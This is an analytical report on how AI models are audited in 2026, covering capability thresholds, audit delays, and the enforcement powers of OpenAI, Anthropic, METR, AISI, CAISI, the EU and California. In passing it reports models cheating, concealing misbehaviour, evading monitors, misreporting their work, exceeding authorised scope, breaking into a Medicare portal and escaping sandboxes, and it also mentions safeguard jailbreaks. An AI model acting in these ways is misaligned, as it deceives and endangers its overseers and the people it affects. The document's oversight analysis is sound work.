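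Poor work also caused some of the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and cited inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in how the department handled complaints.

Both bodies here are public, as federal and state bank supervisors are, but they still read the rule differently. The same difficulty could arise with a standard for AI developers that applies only to models "in significant internal use". A government inspector who relied on developers' disclosures would not know about a model that its developer had decided was not covered.

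### Whether a result crosses a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous capabilities, leaves much to judgement even after testing. Under Version 2, a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement when it can fully automate AI research. The two signs of this are an agent that performs as a superhuman research scientist, and AI models improving by a full generation within a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

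No test score settles whether either sign is present. An agent could be better than any human at running experiments but worse than a student at choosing which ones to run, and two experts could disagree about whether that makes it a superhuman scientist. The second sign looks more like a measurement, but it also requires judgment about which two models are a generation apart and how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than extra chips and staff. It also takes months to observe, and the model is already in use during that time.

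METR had to make this judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable time horizon. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested to METR that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR therefore concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level. The conclusion is plausible, but the method would work less well for a long series of small improvements, because the first model to reach the Critical level could be only slightly better than the one before it.

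The judgement was also not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, which covers models that can break into "many" well-protected systems. Irregular's results for Astra don't settle how many systems are enough or how well protected they must be, so somebody has to decide both. Another company with the same results and a stronger wish to avoid restrictions could have decided that Astra fell short.

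Auditors can disagree about whether a finding is good or bad news. METR saw Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. An auditor with a rule against deceptive models might have failed the model. METR took this as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring, because the misbehaviour was obvious enough to catch, and expected more dangerous tendencies to come to light too.

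METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra fits that description, since OpenAI flagged it less often than Sol and found it harder to monitor. An auditor could therefore count the same drop in flags for or against a model, depending on why they think it happened.

### What narrows the disagreement

**Sharing transcripts and code** is the remedy that has most clearly worked, because it resolved most of the disagreement over mathematics in 2024. But the three institutes looked for an error because their results differed. If all three had made the same mistake, their results would have agreed, and they might never have found it.

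The same weakness affects some of the advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which NAAIMES, the government network, completed in July. It recommends checking in early trials that results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's, and investigating large differences. This is a good way to notice a broken test, but an auditor who looks for mistakes only after disagreeing with the developer will gradually remove the errors that make the developer look bad and keep those that make it look good.

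An auditor can avoid this by fixing its settings and scoring rule in writing before it sees the developer's results, a practice called preregistration. It can also publish its first result beside the corrected one, as Singapore did with its 89.9%.

**Double scoring** means that two people or models judge the same record without seeing each other's verdict. It takes far fewer resources than rerunning the test, and it shows which rules are unclear. But the agreement rate can make the judges seem more reliable than they are. Two judges who each passed 90% of records at random would agree 82% of the time, so an auditor should report its judges' pass rates as well as their agreement rate.

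Narrower questions also help. Singapore and Korea asked whether the agent had disclosed an API key (a password for software) in any email, rather than anything sensitive. Their AI judge then disagreed with people less often than most of the judges in the nine-language exercise did, although the tasks and models also differed. But a narrow question covers only what its author thought of, so an agent that leaked a home address would pass a rule about API keys.

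**Fixed protocols** set the test conditions in advance for everyone. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always make scoring comparable, but standardise prompts and settings only as far as their purpose requires. Its recommendations do not cover the interpretation of results, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or most of the special problems of testing agents. The bodies in this section disagreed most in these areas. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

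#### The cost of fixing a protocol

A fixed protocol becomes less accurate as models improve. ARC Prize used the same Standard harness for all developers, but it didn't show much of what Astra could do with its own memory features. METR's tasks were long enough for earlier models but too short to measure Sol under two of the three scoring rules. Developers may also train their models on a fixed test, deliberately or not, which raises the score without a matching improvement in ability.

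ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores from now on, with a label for each harness. An AI audit could also have two parts. In the first, every auditor would run the same tests with the same settings, so the results would be comparable. In the second, each auditor would choose its own settings and try to get the model to do as much as it could, which would catch abilities that the first part had missed.

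Testing a model under several settings is expensive. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, and the twelve runs on that one test cost about $360,000 in total. Adding settings also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor fails a model that crosses the threshold under any of five settings, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall rate is about 23%. The auditor can reduce it by repeating any failed test under the same settings before reaching a verdict.

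Updating the protocol means that new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. Running one model under both versions gives some idea of the difference, but auditors can't correct the older scores by adding a constant. Keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games by 25 percentage points, while the change of harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points on a different set of games. To compare a new model with an old one, an auditor has to test the old one again, which is possible only if the developer has kept a copy.

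## How long each arrangement takes and where delays arise

An outside audit has five steps: the two sides agree on terms, the developer gives access, the auditor tests the model, both sides review the draft report, and someone publishes it. A release decision needs to wait only for the first three, but the public can't read the findings until the report is published. In several recent cases, the testing took less time than the steps before and after it. Testing a model under several settings teaches the auditor more but takes longer, and the developer may release the model in the meantime.

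### Developers: early tests, late disclosure

A developer needs no contract to test its own model and can start while the model is still in training. It can also move staff at short notice. In the month before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards by transferring staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of looking for and fixing weaknesses before the model's first release.

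Outsiders gain little from this head start if the developer is slow to notice or report a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Dates here are in Australian time, which puts the break-in on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

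| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in | 92 |

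OpenAI documented the break-in about two thirds of the way through the 12 weeks before the email. The company found it only by going back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within a day of discovery would therefore have saved about four weeks. Saving the rest would have required better monitoring.

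The four weeks still mattered, because the portal stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation to give a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A full investigation makes a false alarm less likely. But Services Australia didn't need to know why the agent had broken in before it could repair the portal, so OpenAI could have described the flaw at once and explained the agent's behaviour later.

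The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. They rated the incident's impact as "low", and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. The agency's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to make anything public without mutual consent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long". The criticism is fair, but even a developer that reports promptly needs someone in government ready to receive the report.

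### Independent auditors: contracts and review

According to Zvi, Altman promised embedded assessments on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI signed the agreements 65 days later, on 16 November. OpenAI's two previous flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had come out 69 days apart. An auditor who starts negotiating when one model is released could therefore be waiting for access when the next one comes out.

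Testing did not start when OpenAI signed the agreements. Transluce planned to begin in early December and work for six weeks, finishing in mid-January. That is about four months after Altman's promise, and testing will take up only about a third of that time. Apollo Research, whose team will stay for four months, had given no start date when it announced its pilot, according to UA.News. Even if Apollo had started on the day OpenAI signed, it would not finish until mid-March.

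Some of this delay should happen only once. OpenAI and the assessors had to agree on what the assessors could see, whom they could interview and what they could publish, and much of that agreement can be reused in a second assessment. New disputes over scope could still delay it.

Review can take longer than testing. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Their organisations published a summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the test ended.

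OpenAI received a 61-page internal report before the public saw the findings, and it patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. These included a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have helped anyone trying to evade the monitoring, so part of the ten-week wait may have been justified.

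But the result was out of date by the time it appeared. The researchers had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Readers in October therefore learned that the system had been weak in July, but not how well it worked by then.

Outside auditors can work faster when a developer wants an answer quickly. OpenAI began investigating the Hugging Face attack after an alert on 19 July, and Wijk and colleagues published their inquiry on 26 August. In those five and a half weeks, OpenAI invited them, agreed the scope, gave them access and reviewed their report. Working this fast meant a narrow scope and heavy reliance on AI agents that made mistakes. Contracting and review need not take months, but an auditor can't expect the same urgency for a routine check.

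### Government testers: access and permission to publish

Government institutes can run tests quickly once they have a model. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran the 122 attempts at a cyber challenge that led to its own incident, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Transformer reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, meaning a way past its safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. These figures don't include preparing the tests or interpreting the results, but they suggest that running the model is seldom the slowest part.

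Access can take longer because AISI has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

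Anthropic may not have made that choice freely. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that withholding one model may be a single decision rather than a policy. Even so, a foreign institute may have to wait for the developer's home government as well as the developer.

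AISI's speed in publishing varies. It published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its finding on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after the model's release, although it had tested the model beforehand.

In the United States, the government's AI-testing unit, CAISI, has stopped publishing assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop issuing them while the government put a new executive order into effect. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the body, now renamed CAISSI, had not resumed publication. Its tests may still inform officials and developers, but however quickly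 staff complete them, they give the public no assurance while the results are unpublished.

#### Staff and money

CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That is a lot for a body with an annual allocation of $10 million. Britain's AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and that developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

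The findings may differ because the resources differed, but CAISI may also have reported problems that the developers did not publish. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They called the estimate rough, but it suggests that a law requiring CAISI to test every important model would cause long waits unless the government also paid for more staff.

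#### How long a government may hold a model

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public may wait longer than 30 days because general release typically comes after release to those partners, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes.

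Developers and the public can plan for a known time limit more easily than for an open-ended review. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government does with its 30 days, or whether a shorter window would force it to drop an important test.

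GPT-5.6 is one model whose release waited for government tests. On 26 June, OpenAI limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, an arrangement the company called voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The wider release began 13 days later, on 9 July. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved the release after further testing. The delay was short, but outsiders cannot judge what it achieved because the government has not published what it tested or found.

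### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

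An outside assessment played a part, but it did not come from an appointed auditor. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. When it ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, including some from competitors, all of them could produce the same demonstration.

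If Anthropic is right, the suspension did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the models' performance on the tasks in the report doesn't show what else the bypass might have let an attacker do. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong, but CAISI could not publish its own account.

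Repairs and reviewing the evidence took up much of the 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests. The company blames some of the uncertainty on the lack of an agreed scale of jailbreak severity. It has proposed one based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack takes, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. With such a scale, the government might have decided within a few days whether to keep the model offline during the repairs.

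An earlier test might not have prevented the suspension. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the result had little influence on the decision. Faster testing shortens delays only when decision-makers are waiting for the result.

### When a government has to check a private auditor's work

Governments short of staff can let private auditors do the testing but keep the final decision. This is fast only if the government's check is much shorter than the audit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, allows accredited private reviewers to assess some medical devices, but makes the final decision itself. When FDA staff repeat the private reviewer's work, the manufacturer has to wait for two reviews.

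A similar arrangement covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Private laboratories test them, and a government office then validates the results. The laboratories can hire more people when demand rises, but all their reports go to the same office.

Suppose the laboratories complete 12 reports a month and the office can validate 10. The backlog grows by two reports a month, so after two years 48 are waiting, and a new one will take almost five months to reach the front. Accrediting another laboratory would lengthen the wait, because the office would receive more reports without being able to validate more.

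The office could avoid the queue by accepting reports straight away and repeating a random sample of the tests later. Under the Gujarat regulator's reform, engineering colleges checked 20% of the auditors' readings in this way, without holding up the rest. But some bad products would reach the market before anyone caught the error. That may be tolerable for an encryption module that its maker can update, but less so for an AI model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

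A lack of auditors can also delay the rules themselves. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, partly because technical standards and assessment bodies were missing. Without a standard, neither developers nor assessors know what an audit should check. Enforcing the duties anyway could have kept safe products off the market along with unsafe ones. But until the duties apply, developers can go on selling systems that nobody has to audit, and lists of audit waiting times don't include this delay.

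### When a longer test is worth the wait

Whether a longer test is worthwhile depends on how many more faults it would find and how much harm they would do. Suppose that 20% of models fail a standard, that a one-week test misses half of them and that a four-week test misses a fifth. The short test would let through failing models in 10% of audits and the long one in 4%. If each week of delay costs $50 million, the three extra weeks cost $150 million and prevent the release of a failing model in 6% of audits. The longer test is worthwhile if releasing a failing model does more than $2.5 billion of harm on average.

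As with self-audits, the potential damage would have to be greater for a developer to consider the longer test worthwhile than for the public to do so. If the developer bore a fifth of the harm, the test would pay for itself, from the developer's point of view, only when a bad release did more than $12.5 billion of damage.

Delays can also harm the public. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners to help them defend software against attack. They lost access during the suspension, and some regained it after two weeks. White House adviser David Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times. His warning applied to any testing body, and it is hard to assess without knowing what the extra tests would find.

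An auditor can sometimes save time without missing more problems. UK AISI has published a tool that stops tests early once their results are clear and keeps running those that are still uncertain. For example, if the threshold is a success rate of one in ten and a model has succeeded in all of its first 20 attempts, another 80 will not change the verdict. The auditor should decide before testing when to stop, because stopping whenever the result looks good will pass too many models.

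Auditors can especially easily miss the last test before a release, because they can test a repair only after the developer has made it, when the release date is close. AISI had no proper chance to test the repair for GPT-5.5. Its experts had needed only six hours to find the original fault, so a standard could reasonably require the developer to delay the release for a few days while the auditor attacks the repaired version. If the attack failed, that would not prove that the safeguards work, but it would be better evidence than the developer's assurance.

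### Continuous auditing

Auditors could avoid some of these delays by working with a developer throughout training instead of arriving just before a release. They would agree on terms and access once, then test each important checkpoint as it appeared.

Suppose a full set of tests takes six weeks and the developer finishes changing the model two weeks before the planned release. An auditor who sees only the final version would finish four weeks late. An auditor who had already tested an earlier checkpoint could spend those two weeks testing whatever had changed, so the release would happen on time with almost all the same work done.

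The method is safe only if the auditor can tell which changes matter. Developers often add or adjust safeguards late, and a small change to a filter can create a new way to bypass it. Tests of a model's abilities, such as writing attack software, probably stay valid longer than tests of its safeguards, so the auditor should save most of the final two weeks for testing the safeguards.

Continuous auditing would also cover problems unrelated to a release. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working inside OpenAI, and no test of a finished product would have caught the break-in. An assessor reading the monitoring records in June might have noticed it before August, although it would have been difficult to find among billions of runs.

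Keeping assessors permanently at each company takes a lot of people, however. Six assessors at each of the six companies that signed the White House document would total 36, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff for all its work. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) describes the same trade-off in government testing, where continuing discussion between testers and developers would make assessments more thorough but take more time and money from both sides.

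Assessors who stay for years may also become less strict. Short, Toffel and Hugill found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the same factory before. Replacing the assessors regularly would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to learn the developer's systems. A developer could instead replace one or two assessors every few months, so that the team always included both people who knew where to look and people seeing the evidence for the first time.

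## What each body can do after a bad result

Even an accurate and timely audit protects nobody if the developer carries on as before. A developer can stop a training run or cancel a release within hours. An independent auditor can publish its findings or resign. A government can order changes, impose fines or sue, but only where the law allows it.

### Developers

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network controls and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An outside body could have acted as quickly only if it had been watching the run and had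 the authority to stop it.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents used unknown software flaws and badly configured services to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

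But OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and OpenAI could have invited outsiders to look for them before it restarted.

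#### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also shelved a product because of its own tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

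GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult jobs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, sees a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI therefore held back a model that many customers would probably have found more useful, even though no law required it to.

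OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is good evidence that developers sometimes act on bad results, but the company gave up only an upgrade, because its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale. Jain said that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether earlier models would have passed. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from running the model internally, and both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in began during internal use.

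In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and released it with stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this version reached the Critical level for cyber capability and was the company's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded much as it had in September, by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters.

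When OpenAI finds a dangerous capability in a model, it changes the safeguards but may still release the model. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it makes auditing them more important than auditing the model's abilities. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests to learn whether OpenAI fixed the faults in GPT-6.1 or lowered its standards.

The company has also failed to use its power when it should have. Before the Hugging Face attack, it let the tests continue despite several warnings. By September it was reacting much faster, but that was after a public scandal, so its speed then may be weak evidence of how it would behave without public scrutiny.

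#### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more dangerous models, Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The main argument for the change is that a pause by one company may protect nobody. If three companies sell models that can help a criminal break into a bank and one withdraws its model, the criminal can use one of the others. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5 when it showed that weaker models could produce the same attack code.

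The argument is weaker for accidents inside a company. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of their agents and causing serious harm. The chance of at least one such accident is about 3% if all three continue and about 2% if one pauses, so a single company's pause removes about a third of the risk even though its competitors continue. The worst incidents of 2026 were accidents of this kind.

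A condition about competitors also excuses developers from pausing when they are level with one another, which is when they are under the most pressure to cut corners. If every leading company adopted the same rule and none believed it was well ahead, none would pause, even if all would have preferred to pause together. OpenAI's 11-day stop shows that a company will sometimes stop alone, but a short stop sets a company back far less than one that lasts until someone solves a difficult safety problem.

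### Independent auditors

Independent auditors can't order a developer to do anything, but they can still change its behaviour if it wants to know about its faults or if someone more powerful reads their report.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations, tested OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI changed it in response to their findings, although the researchers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had little reason to resist, because it needed the monitoring to work and could repair it without withdrawing a product.

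GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an outside finding that did not stop a release. Before the release, UK AISI, a government body with no more legal power over OpenAI than METR has, saw Astra carry out unrequested simulated supply-chain attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

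OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its "most aligned model", citing the better result from its own test. The system card included sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, so OpenAI had at least some outside results by then. It may have weighed AISI's finding and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could reasonably have argued for release on the grounds that AISI had tested the model without the standard safeguards, and that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

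The two Astra decisions are still hard to reconcile. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for going beyond its authorised scope. The same day, AISI published its finding of the same kind of fault in the model OpenAI already had on sale. The new model may have been worse, but nobody outside the company can check without a published threshold.

Amazon's researchers had no authority over Anthropic, but their report on Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model and Anthropic to suspend it. AISI's finding on Astra led to no comparable order. The difference probably depended more on who acted on each report than on which fault was worse.

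#### Resigning and suing

An auditor that the developer ignores can also resign. Resignation is a strong signal when the public learns the reason, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from giving it. The auditor also loses access to the next model, and the developer can hire a replacement that asks fewer questions. A contract could help by requiring the developer to announce any resignation and let the auditor explain it, withholding only trade secrets.

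Non-profits can go to court, but those that do tend to be campaigners, not auditors. In November, Public Citizen and other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, arguing that the companies could not adequately control their systems. If a court agreed, the consequences would be much larger than any critical report could bring. But campaigners would need evidence, and most of the detailed evidence is inside the companies or covered by agreements that limit what auditors may disclose.

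### The European Commission

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers of any body discussed here. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that the office can evaluate a model before release. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

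An investigation would normally begin with a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis and set a deadline, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission appears not to have fined any company or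 restricted any model under these rules by early December.

It is too soon to call this timid. The powers were four months old, and a regulator that ordered a recall before reading a company's documents would probably lose in court. But researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to act early. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, as saying that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

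The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An OpenAI engineer who is afraid to speak to an assessor from the company's approved list could report a problem there without going through OpenAI. The office could then ask the company for a specific document, which is much more useful than asking whether it has any problems.

#### How large a fine would have to be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% is the larger figure.

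Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion must either break a safety rule or delay a model at a cost of €500 million. It could be fined at most €1.2 billion. If it cared only about money, the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying the full amount were above 42%. A smaller fine or a good chance of hiding the violation would make breaking the rule profitable.

The power to withdraw a model from the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine, because losing that market could cost a developer far more. But the Commission would find it harder to use, because European customers would lose the product too. Withdrawal also wouldn't stop a developer from running the model in its own offices in California.

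Political pressure may also restrain the Commission. Soares reports that after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In Kenya, a union's resistance seems to have weakened a government programme that a charity ran more successfully. A foreign government's resistance could similarly weaken enforcement, so that companies stop expecting anyone to apply the rules even though the rules haven't changed.

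The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment. Until those are ready, it must rely heavily on what developers and outside evaluators report.

### The US federal government

A proposal in May 2026 called for federal review of powerful AI models before release. The executive order that followed on 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day scheme, which gives officials time to examine a model but no general right to block it.

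The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. A company that signed it could release a model that its external auditor had failed and face no penalty under the accord. Public embarrassment might still deter the company, but only if the auditor could publish the result.

The federal government has some power to restrict models. Its request led to GPT-5.6 being held back, and it used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. Both actions were faster than anything the Commission has done.

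But export controls don't depend on a published safety standard, and CAISI's tests of Fable 5 seem to have had little influence on the decision. A developer therefore can't know in advance which result would lead to a ban, so it has less reason to fix any particular fault and might gain more by working on good relations with the White House.

Some US lawmakers have proposed that developers build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk, according to Soares. Such a switch would have helped little before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could already have stopped its agents but staff saw no need to. A law would also have to specify who decides to use the switch and on what evidence.

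### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state argues that the company broke a law against unfair competition by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its unsafe testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms a community at large. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

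The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is less than a large AI developer can spend on a single test. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

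OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Anthropic's models have also broken into other companies' systems, which supports his argument that the problem is shared. But that doesn't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate, and the claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI said.

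#### What a subpoena obtained

So far, California seems to have obtained much less evidence from OpenAI by subpoena than Wijk and colleagues, who had no legal powers, saw at the company's invitation. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so it should let a state see more than an invited auditor. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

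An invited auditor quickly gets access to what the developer is willing to share, while a state can compel the developer to hand over the rest, though this may take years. In California's lawsuit, a court may eventually order OpenAI to hand over material that it would never show an invited auditor. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as saying that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

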